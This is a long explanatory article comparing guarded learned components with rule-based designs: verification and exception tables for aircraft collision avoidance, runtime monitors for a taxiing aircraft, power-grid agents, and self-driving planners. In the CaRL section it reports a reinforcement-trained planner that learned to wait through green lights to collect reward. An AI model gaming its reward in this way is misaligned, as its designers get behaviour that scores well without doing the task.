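The method was slow even on these very small networks of 300 nodes. Checking one property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the software timed out on four more. It also timed out on the only network tested for another property, that a large vertical separation never leads to a strong turn. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. The software also used rounded arithmetic, which leaves a slight chance of error in the proofs.

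*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the type often used for images. It is still difficult to specify in pixels what a network should recognise.

These proofs cover single instructions, but a collision results from a series of them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines verification with a model of how the aircraft move. The method divides the possible situations into small cells and uses a verification tool to find every instruction the network might give in each cell. Where there are several, it assumes the worst one. Dynamic programming then gives an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. Smaller cells make the limit tighter but take more computing, so the method subdivides mainly where the network's instruction changes.

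### An exception table for the network's mistakes

With a Safety Net, engineers compare the network with the original table in every listed situation and store the table's instruction in an exception table wherever the two differ, so they do not have to prove that the network is right. In flight, the system checks the exception table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. A less accurate network makes the exception table longer but does not change the system's answers.

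*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, DLR, August 2026) reports results for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS orders turns, and VCAS orders climbs and descents. The table gives the paper's figures, except for the number of situations, which is calculated from its grid sizes. A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte.

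| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the exceptions included, both systems match the original tables in every listed situation. The VCAS networks are wrong in only about one situation in 45, but those errors require about 800,000 exceptions, which take up 99.4 percent of the memory. The team estimates that a more compact file format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

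Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, which implies a reduction by a factor of about 860 for HCAS and 18 for VCAS. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. HCAS, for example, assumes one fixed speed for both aircraft. The team acknowledges that a full-scale version would be considerably larger.

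At this reduced scale, a plain list with one byte for the best instruction in each situation would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets as built. The study shows that the guard corrects the network, but not yet that the network saves memory. The networks also learn only which instruction is best. ACAS X needs the scores too, to average them over several possible positions when its sensor readings are uncertain.

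### Between the grid points

Real encounters almost always fall between the situations listed in the table. The DLR system rounds to the nearest one and gives the instruction stored for it, so its output always matches an entry in the original table, but that entry may not suit the aircraft's actual positions. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can misplace an aircraft 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet to the side. A horizontal separation of less than 500 feet is one of the two conditions that define a near mid-air collision.

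An earlier Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and others published in 2021, covers situations between the grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification software, including Reluplex, to check whether the network's instructions throughout each box were consistent with the table. Any box the software could not confirm went into the exception table. This guarantee is stronger, but it takes much more work per situation, and the team applied it only to aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation left. The DLR check covers a wider range of times before the aircraft meet, but only at the grid points.

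Both guarantees concern agreement with the table, which may itself contain mistakes. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, consider it infeasible to verify ACAS X directly, because its core table produces at least half a trillion cases. Instead, they proved which manoeuvres avoid a collision under stated limits on how sharply each aircraft can manoeuvre. Engineers can check the table's instructions against those results.

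### A taxiing aircraft that can stop

Nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible camera image, so engineers can't check everything an image-based component might do. They can instead use the Simplex design, in which a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects any, it switches control to a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

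Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, has become a common test case. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines a version with a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A network uses the camera's images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to that line, and a hand-written controller steers using these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

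Aviation engineers normally trace every piece of code back to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all of it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that this does not work for a neural network, because nothing in its code corresponds to a requirement. It proposes surrounding the network with monitors and, ideally, proving that the combined system will always behave safely. The network "may still contain surprises", but they should no longer affect safety.

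Darren Cofer's team at Collins tried this with Boeing's taxiing software in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration is evidence that the switch to the fallback works, but it doesn't show how often the monitors would catch a defect the team had not introduced.

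*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports later simulations in which the camera image deteriorated partway down the runway, for example because of darkness, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. Over 80 percent of the runs in which the monitor intervened would otherwise have ended in failure. The rate of incorrect interventions was near zero, presumably because an intervention counted as correct if the network's estimates had become unreliable, even if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without it.

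A gentler fallback slows the aircraft whenever a detector flags an image, and stops it only if the problem continues. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) presents two runs in which TaxiNet left the runway without the fallback but stayed on it with the fallback. The extra computing lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 times a second, a modest reduction for a slow-moving aircraft.

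These results depend on a taxiing aircraft usually being able to stop safely. In flight, the fallback has to be able to fly the aircraft because stopping is not an option.

These systems also depend on what the monitor can detect. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists a controller malfunction and hidden centreline markings as separate causes of drifting off the centreline. A monitor that checks steering commands may catch a malfunction. But if snow covers the markings, a monitor that relies on the same camera as the network could be just as wrong. One that uses satellite positioning could still detect the drift.

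### Power grids, where rules decide when to act

In power-grid contests, hand-written rules keep the learned component inactive most of the time. The French grid operator RTE started the contest series Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019, in which competitors write software agents to keep a simulated grid running. If a line carries too much current for too long, it disconnects, and the current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. An agent can cheaply reroute current by changing the connections inside substations, or it can adjust the output of power plants, which costs more.

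*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2020 contest, which tested agents on 24 separate weeks. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than doing nothing and 80 if it survived every week, with up to 20 more points for reducing costs. On the track where an opponent disconnected lines at random times, a learned agent from Baidu won with 59.26 points, while the organisers' rule-based agent scored about 25.

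In the other track, which varied the share of renewable energy, a simple rule-based agent came second with 49.32 points, close behind Baidu's 51.06. The rule-based agent simulated about 200 selected actions to decide what to do.

The leading learned agents were hybrids too. They followed rules such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit, and they simulated their preferred actions before choosing one. That rule prevents needless interference with a stable grid, and the simulation guards against bad actions. But the simulation relies on forecasts, so a wrong forecast can make a bad action look safe.

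Baidu's agent differed from the organisers' agent in many ways, so the margin between them does not show how much of the improvement came from learning. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison between a rule-based and a learned version of the design that came second on the track with the opponent. Both versions act only when a line exceeds 90 percent of its capacity. The rule-based version simulates the actions on a list and picks the one that leaves the lowest load on the busiest line. In the learned version, a network ranks the actions, and the agent tries them in that order until it finds a suitable one.

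The researchers added two rules. One favours actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed. Once every line is below 80 percent of capacity, the other restores the grid's original layout if a simulation supports it. The researchers then ran the 24 test weeks 30 times with different random events.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Earlier expert system | 26.45 |
| Rule-based, original | 38.44 |
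| Rule-based, with both new rules | 48.90 |
| Learned, with both new rules | 49.12 |

The two rules added more than ten points. The learned agent scored 0.22 higher than the improved rule-based agent, a difference well within chance variation (p = 0.85). It decided faster because it simulated fewer actions, which could matter on a larger grid. Baidu's winning agent scored higher in 2020, but it could also adjust power plants, unlike the agents in this comparison, so its score is not clear evidence for learning either.

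Later contest agents also combine the two approaches. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a starter agent with hand-written rules and a trained component. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses an adaptation of the 2023 winner, with added safety rules, as a strong baseline.

The best recent result comes from a much smaller grid with 14 substations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) measured how much of a four-week period each agent survived. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5 percent of the period, a standard learned agent 40.3 percent, and a learned agent with supporting rules 91.8 percent. An agent that combined a neural network with a search through sequences of actions reached 98.43 percent. It searched only when a line's load passed a fixed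 threshold. The last two figures are averages of the best performance in each of four training runs, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

The study did not include a rule-based agent that could search in the same way, so it cannot show whether learning beats rules. One of its experiments suggests that much of the agent's performance came from the search. When the researchers removed the network's guidance from the search, the agent survived 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 for the original version, and it needed less training. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to run a grid.

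### When a guard makes the whole system safer

A simple formula gives the risk of a learned component with a guard:

hazard rate = learned error rate × share the guard misses + false-trip rate × harm per trip

The learned error rate is the number of dangerous errors per hour. A false trip is an intervention when nothing was wrong, and the harm per trip is the probability that a false trip causes an accident.

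In an invented example, the learned component makes 0.001 dangerous errors per hour, and the guard misses 1 percent of them. The guard also trips falsely 0.01 times per hour, and each false trip has a 0.0001 chance of causing an accident. The combined system's hazard rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000011 per hour. If a rule-based design has a hazard rate of 0.00005 per hour, the combined system is about 4.5 times safer, even though the learned component alone would be 20 times as dangerous as the rules.

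The result depends heavily on the guard's coverage, the share of dangerous errors it catches.

| Design | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, 99% coverage | 11 |
| Hybrid, 95.1% coverage | 50 |
| Rules alone | 50 |
| Hybrid, 90% coverage | 101 |
| Learned component, no guard | 1,000 |

In this case, a hybrid whose guard catches 90 percent of errors is twice as dangerous as the rules. The guard would have to catch about 95.1 percent for the hybrid to be as safe as the rules.

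The formula assumes that the fallback always works once the guard has caught an error, and that false trips are nearly harmless. If one false trip in 250 caused an accident instead of one in 10,000, the hybrid with 99 percent coverage would lose its advantage. The higher rate is plausible for a car that brakes hard in front of a truck. Making the guard more sensitive may not help, because it would probably also cause more false trips.

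The error rate is also hard to measure, since one bad estimate rarely sends an aircraft off the runway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet, its controller and the aircraft together as a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states. Engineers can use this model to calculate the effect of a series of errors. But if the state includes only the aircraft's position and direction, the model treats the error in each image as independent of earlier errors, whereas snow on the markings could cause errors in every image in a row.

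The greatest threat to this calculation is that the guard and the learned component may fail in the same conditions. Suppose the guard catches 99 percent of errors in ordinary conditions, but 10 percent of the learned component's errors happen in conditions where the guard catches none. The guard then catches 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 percent of all errors, and the hybrid has 110 accidents per million hours, more than twice as many as the rules. With these figures, the hybrid loses its advantage if 4 percent of the errors happen in such conditions. A separate sensor or a different method of detection reduces this risk, but a second network trained on the same images may not.

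Testing can reveal shared blind spots only if the tests include the conditions that cause them. To be 95 percent confident that coverage exceeds the break-even point, engineers would need to see the guard catch about 60 dangerous errors in a row. At 0.001 errors per hour, that would take around 60,000 hours of representative operation. Planting faults, as Cofer's team did, gives results sooner, but the guard may catch planted faults more easily than real ones.

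## Rule-based and learned planners for self-driving cars in simulation

A self-driving car's planner chooses a path and speed from a list of nearby objects and a description of the road. This input is much tidier than a camera image, so if learning helps most with recognition, there is little reason to expect a learned planner to beat rules. In 2023, rule-based planners drove clearly better than learned ones. Learned planners have since caught up on several tests, often with the help of rules. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation.

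### The Intelligent Driver Model

Many rule-based planners build on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead that Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. It gives the car's acceleration at each moment:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (target gap / gap)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed on an empty road, and a is the highest acceleration it uses. The exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls off as the car nears its desired speed. The target gap grows with the car's speed and with Δv, the speed at which it is closing on the car ahead:

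target gap = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

The minimum gap s₀ is the distance the car leaves in a standing queue, T is the time headway, and b is a comfortable braking rate.

In this example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s. The car ahead is 20 metres away and travelling at 5 m/s. The headway is 1.5 seconds, the minimum gap 2 metres, the acceleration 1 m/s², the comfortable braking 1.5 m/s² and the exponent 4.

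target gap = 2 + 10 × 1.5 + 10 × 5 / (2√1.5) = 2 + 15 + 20.4 = 37.4 m

acceleration = 1 × [1 − (10/15)⁴ − (37.4/20)²] = 1 − 0.2 − 3.5 = −2.7 m/s²

The car therefore brakes at 2.7 m/s², whereas on an empty road it would have accelerated at 0.8 m/s². If the car ahead kept its speed, braking at a little over 0.6 m/s² would just avoid a collision. IDM brakes about four times as hard because the gap is only about half the target. As the car slows, the target gap shrinks and the braking eases, until the car settles at 5 m/s about 9.6 metres behind the car ahead.

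IDM controls only speed. To steer, an IDM planner finds a route on a map and follows the centreline of the lane, so it cannot change lanes or go around a parked car.

### How PDM-Closed builds on IDM

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that no single desired speed suited IDM in every situation. Some values made the car aggressive and others made it too slow. Their planner, PDM-Closed, tries several and picks the best:

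1. It assumes that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
2. It runs IDM with five desired speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, along three lines: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals.
3. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, including the way the car's controller would deviate from the planned path.
4. It scores each proposal for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the highest. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

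No part of PDM-Closed learns from data. Like the rule-based agents in the power-grid contests, it gets much of its strength from simulating its options before it acts.

### Imitation and trial and error

An imitation-trained planner learns from recordings of human drivers. For each moment in a recording, a neural network receives the road layout and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network to bring its paths as close as possible to the ones the humans drove. It does not check what would happen if the car followed the network's path instead.

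A reinforcement-trained planner learns by trial and error in a simulator. It acts, the simulator computes the consequences, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The planner trains on its own mistakes, so if it drifts towards the kerb, it also gets practice at steering back.

The difficulty is choosing the reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an older planner called Roach. Its reward included points for matching a target speed that hand-written rules calculated. The target at a red light was zero, so a stationary car kept earning points. During training, the planner sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one.

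Their own planner, CaRL, has a simpler reward:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Each penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while the car breaks it. A collision brings the final penalty and ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. Because a route has a fixed length, the car gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

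### The 2023 result

Most of these comparisons use nuPlan, a simulator with 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its tests. In the open-loop test, a planner gets points for proposing a path close to the one the human drove. In the closed-loop tests, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds, while the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

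The closed-loop score is a weighted average of four marks: safe time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The simulator then multiplies the average by factors for serious failures. A car that makes 80 percent of the expected progress and is otherwise perfect gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 94 out of 100. If the car causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores zero for that test. An overall score of 94 could mean slightly slow driving in every test, or perfect driving in 94 of every 100 tests and a crash in the other 6.

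Dauner and colleagues ran several planners on 1,118 nuPlan tests.

| Planner | Design | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
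| Replay of the human driver | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned planners matched the human drivers much more closely than IDM did, but IDM, then 23 years old, drove better than all of them. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner even though its only inputs are the lane's centreline and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other vehicles, so a high open-loop score is evidently a poor measure of how well a planner avoids them.

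Replaying the human driver's path scored 80 in reactive traffic, because the other vehicles no longer moved as they had in the original recording. PDM-Closed's score of 92 is therefore not evidence that it drives better than a person.

Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned component. The hybrid had an open-loop score of 84, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, but their closed-loop scores were the same. The learned component adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. When the team let the learned component adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

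### Why good imitators drove badly

The main cause is drift. In a closed-loop test, if the planner chooses a path five centimetres too far to the left, the car goes there and is not returned to the recorded path. Human drivers were seldom in that exact position, so the planner has fewer relevant examples and its next error is likely to be larger, which takes the car still further from the training data. In one test that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, PDM-Open extrapolated its own errors in this way until the car left the road. IDM avoided this because it follows a centreline on the map, which doesn't move when the car strays.

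Imitation-trained planners also tend to copy past motion. Cars rarely change speed abruptly, so a car's motion over the last two seconds predicts its next motion well. A network can get a good open-loop score largely by continuing that motion, with little use of the reasons for it, such as a traffic light. In closed loop, the recent motion is the planner's own, so by continuing it, the planner also continues its mistakes.

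Dauner and colleagues' tests of PDM-Open fit this explanation. In a version without the centreline, adding the past two seconds of motion to the inputs raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, which receives no information about the car's own motion, had the worst open-loop score of the learned planners and the best closed-loop scores.

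A smaller part of the gap comes from nuPlan's controller, which does not follow planned paths exactly. PDM-Closed allows for this when it simulates its proposals, but imitation-trained planners do not. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a more accurate controller raised the score of its learned planner, LAD, from 78.4 to 82.5.

### How the gap has narrowed

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer planner that still learns by imitation but accounts for people driving differently in the same situation. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that minimises its average error may plan a path straight into it. The Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce paths for the car and its neighbours, so it can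 settle on one side. Its inputs leave out the car's own speed and acceleration, because earlier studies had found that this improved closed-loop driving.

Engineers can use hand-written rules to refine a learned planner's output. The rules create variants of the learned path, add rule-based proposals, score all of them much as PDM-Closed does, and pick the one with the highest score.

Rule-based planners have improved too. PDM-Closed chooses its route once, at the start of a test, and cannot change lanes. RAD, by Ghosh and colleagues, looks for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It also considers typical paths that the team extracted from human drives in nuPlan, so it is not purely hand-written.

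The table gives scores on nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 tests and on a hard set. RAD's scores come from Ghosh and colleagues. Look (2026) collected the others in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.

| Planner | Design | Standard, replayed | Standard, reactive | Hard, replayed | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
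| RAD | Mostly rule-based | – | 92.3 | – | 80.5 |
| CaRL | Learned (reinforcement) | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned (imitation) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

On the standard set, reinforcement learning has nearly closed the gap without any rules in the planner itself. With longer training, a version of CaRL scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, and GIGAFLOW, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 93.8, both slightly above PDM-Closed. Imitation alone still does much worse in reactive traffic, where refinement adds 10 points on the standard set and nearly 13 on the hard one.

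The collision part of the score is more relevant to safety. Jaeger and colleagues report collision scores in reactive traffic of 97.9 for PDM-Closed, 97.1 for CaRL and 93.1 for Diffusion Planner without refinement. If every collision scored zero, those scores would mean about 23, 32 and 77 collisions in 1,118 tests. The difference between 23 and 32 could easily be chance, but 77 is clearly worse.

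Researchers built the hard set from situations that PDM-Closed handles badly, so the set makes PDM-Closed look weaker than it is. RAD's score suggests that many of these situations are hard only for a planner that cannot change lanes or find a new route. In a separate test of RAD's additions, finding a new route at every step accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, and the paths from human drives accounted for about a quarter.

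Ghosh and colleagues argue that difficult situations, such as unclear right of way, need a planner that can reason about them. Their learned planner, LAD, uses a small language model to do this. On InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and extra vehicles to nuPlan, PDM-Closed scored 42, LAD 40 and RAD 72. A hybrid of RAD and LAD scored 74. The language model may have helped, but RAD's better rules account for nearly all of the hybrid's improvement over PDM-Closed.

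### Whether nuPlan favours rules

In nuPlan's reactive tests, the other vehicles follow the same formula that IDM and PDM-Closed use. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. But this advantage cannot be the main reason for the 2023 result, because PDM-Closed did equally well in replayed traffic, where the other vehicles repeat the recorded movements of real drivers.

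Neither kind of simulated traffic is realistic. Dauner and colleagues describe the replayed vehicles as too aggressive, because they ignore the self-driving car, and the reactive vehicles as too passive.

Another objection is that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function very similar to nuPlan's, so it is partly optimising for the test, unlike an imitation-trained planner. The same objection applies to hybrids that use a similar scoring function for refinement, and to some extent to CaRL, because its designers wanted a reward that could only be maximised by also maximising the benchmark score.

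Look's results suggest that this advantage is small on the standard set. One of Look's rule-based planners, which uses its own cost function, scored 90.0 in replayed traffic and 90.4 in reactive traffic, two to three points below PDM-Closed. On the hard set it scored 75.3 and 79.3, well above PDM-Closed. However, Look tuned this planner's settings on 84 nuPlan training scenarios using the official score, so the planner was not completely independent of the benchmark.

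The most serious objection is that perception in nuPlan is almost perfect. Software identified the objects after the drives, using sensor data from before and after each moment, and the planners also receive a detailed map. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the objects' positions and sizes, which lowered Urban Driver's score from 67 to 64. But they did not remove any objects, and failing to detect a pedestrian is far more dangerous than misplacing one by half a metre. They also tested only learned planners this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether imperfect perception affects rule-based planners more or less than learned ones.

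Cleaner tests of planning also give little evidence of how a planner will perform in new places. A version of Urban Driver trained only in Las Vegas scored 57 there in reactive traffic, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A planner that follows the map's centrelines should have less trouble switching to the left side of the road, although the team did not report a comparison.

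### Sixteen textbook planners with learned perception

Look's study, from November 2026, tests rule-based planners with the imperfect perception of a real driving model. UniAD, published in 2023, is a neural network that turns camera images into a driving path. Along the way, it lists objects, forecasts their movements and outlines the road. Look kept this perception and replaced only the learned planner. The replacements received no detailed map and passed their paths to the same controller, so any difference in driving comes from the planner.

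Look built sixteen planners from standard textbook methods by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. The path methods are:

- a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles
- A-star, which searches a grid for the cheapest way around stationary obstacles
- hybrid A-star, which searches only paths with curves that a car can drive
- RRT-star, which grows a tree of random drivable paths.

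The driving methods are:

- a lattice, which compares a set of possible manoeuvres and picks the cheapest one without a collision
- optimisation, which adjusts steering and acceleration over the next three seconds to minimise a cost
- a speed search, which keeps to the path and decides only when to be where
- a dynamic window, which compares simple arcs and discards any on which the car could not stop in time.

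The optimisation method minimises a cost function that people wrote, as was done to produce the tables in ACAS X, but it calculates while the car is driving and uses one forecast for each vehicle instead of probabilities for several possible movements.

The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and adds cars to them. Each of the 436 scenarios ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes its route, or after about 100 seconds. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

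| Path method | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A-star | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A-star | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT-star | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen did better than UniAD's planner and seven did worse. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. Picking the best of sixteen biases the top score upward somewhat, but that score, 41.8, is about seven standard errors above UniAD's. Look copied all the planners' settings from another dataset, nuScenes, and did not tune them for HUGSIM.

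In Look's open-loop tests on nuScenes, the lattice on a reference line came closest to the human paths. Its average error was 0.74 metres, compared with 0.95 for UniAD's planner and 0.87 for the planner that won in HUGSIM. In HUGSIM, the lattice beat UniAD by less than three points, so the top planner in the open-loop tests was again not the best driver.

### Where the rules helped

The benefit of the best textbook planner, hybrid A-star with optimisation, depended on what the inserted car was doing.

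| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

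UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The path search treats a stationary car as an obstacle and plans a path around it, unless the car is directly ahead in the lane and may be waiting in traffic. For an oncoming car, the optimisation compares the two vehicles' expected positions at each moment and plans for the self-driving car to make room or wait.

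The same method fails when another car steers towards the test car, because it compares positions using UniAD's forecasts, which don't predict the turn. In the worst cases, the test car had already passed by the time the other car arrived if UniAD's planner was driving, but was still in the other car's path under the slower textbook planner.

Slower driving explains only part of the overall gain. The textbook planner starts more gently than UniAD's, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s. But it gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed over the first four seconds, and only 4 points where it drove much more slowly.

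The comparison also helps separate planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented those crashes. In another 131 of the 182, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat these runs with perfect object positions, so it is unknown how many of the crashes were due to perception.

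HUGSIM may overstate the benefit of going around obstacles, because it does not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road. nuPlan does penalise this, and the same textbook planner scored only 81.6 on its standard set in replayed traffic. On nuPlan, planners that searched for their own paths tended to cut corners through the oncoming lane. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, so the study does not show how the planners handle pedestrians or cyclists.

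### Newer learned models

Look's study covers only UniAD's perception, and UniAD is more than three years old. Look also describes an earlier finding, published in 2024 by the team that built NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator for crash scenarios. In their tests, a simple braking rule using UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's own planner. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that UniAD's planner is weak, but weaker evidence that learned planners in general are.

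Some newer learned models score higher than the best textbook planner in HUGSIM. On the same 436 scenarios, the textbook planner scored 41.8, compared with 44.9 for WA-JEPA and 35.3 for DrivoR, both recent learned models. WA-JEPA did better in the easy and medium scenarios and slightly better in the extreme ones, while the textbook planner led in the hard ones by 34.8 to 30.6. The learned models TerraTransfer++, DriveZero-Scale and DriveZero have scored 54.7, 48.7 and 42.6 with other versions of the simulator or other sets of scenarios. These figures are only a rough guide, because UniAD's score varies between 25.7 and 34.5 across versions.

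WA-JEPA and the others do their own perception and planning, so their lead over a textbook planner that uses UniAD's perception could come from either. Settling the question would require repeating Look's substitution with a newer model.

### Hand-written corrections to a learned plan

Engineers can keep a learned planner and still benefit from rules. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) adds hand-written corrections to VAD, a learned driving model from 2023. The software creates several variants of VAD's path that balance progress against distance from other road users. It discards any variant that would come within five centimetres of another road user's predicted position, and follows the centre of the route if none is left. A separate rule limits the car's speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle that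 a forward radar detects.

On 220 routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, the corrections raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9. Collisions fell from 117 to 97 even though the car drove further, so the rate per kilometre fell by almost a third, from 8.2 to 5.6. These rates are high because each route contains a situation designed to be dangerous.

The team then removed parts of the system on 36 of the routes. The complete system had 10 collisions. It had 17 without the check on predicted positions, and 16 without the radar rule and the accompanying smoother braking. The improvement therefore comes partly from rules and partly from an additional sensor, since the radar can detect obstacles that the cameras miss.

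Removing the incentive to make progress cut collisions to 2, but it also cut completed routes from 22 to 15. The team suspects that some collisions were avoided because the car stalled before it reached the danger. The complete system has the better driving score, but an engineer interested only in safety might not choose it.

The system is also not yet fast enough for a real car. VAD and the corrections together take about 230 milliseconds per decision. The simulated car needs a new decision every 50 milliseconds, so CARLA pauses the simulation until each one is ready.

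A simpler hybrid has already driven on real roads. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024) combined a small imitation-trained network with an optimisation step that keeps the path within the lane and away from obstacles. In simulation, the network's own path often crossed the lane boundaries, and the optimisation step corrected it. The team then installed the planner in a six-seat electric shuttle with a top speed of 30 km/h. They report that it stayed in its lane and avoided collisions in real traffic, and was most reliable below 15 km/h. The trial shows that such a planner can work on a road, but they give no crash or error rates. Measuring how safe it is would require crash records from a much larger fleet.

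## Automatic emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe collision

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) combines learned recognition with hand-written rules. It is already in millions of cars, so researchers can measure its effect in crash records. In 2018, an Uber test car that also used this hybrid design hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### How emergency braking works

An AEB system first recognises an object ahead, usually from camera and radar data. It then estimates the time to collision by dividing distance by closing speed, much as TCAS II does for aircraft. If that time falls below a threshold, the system brakes.

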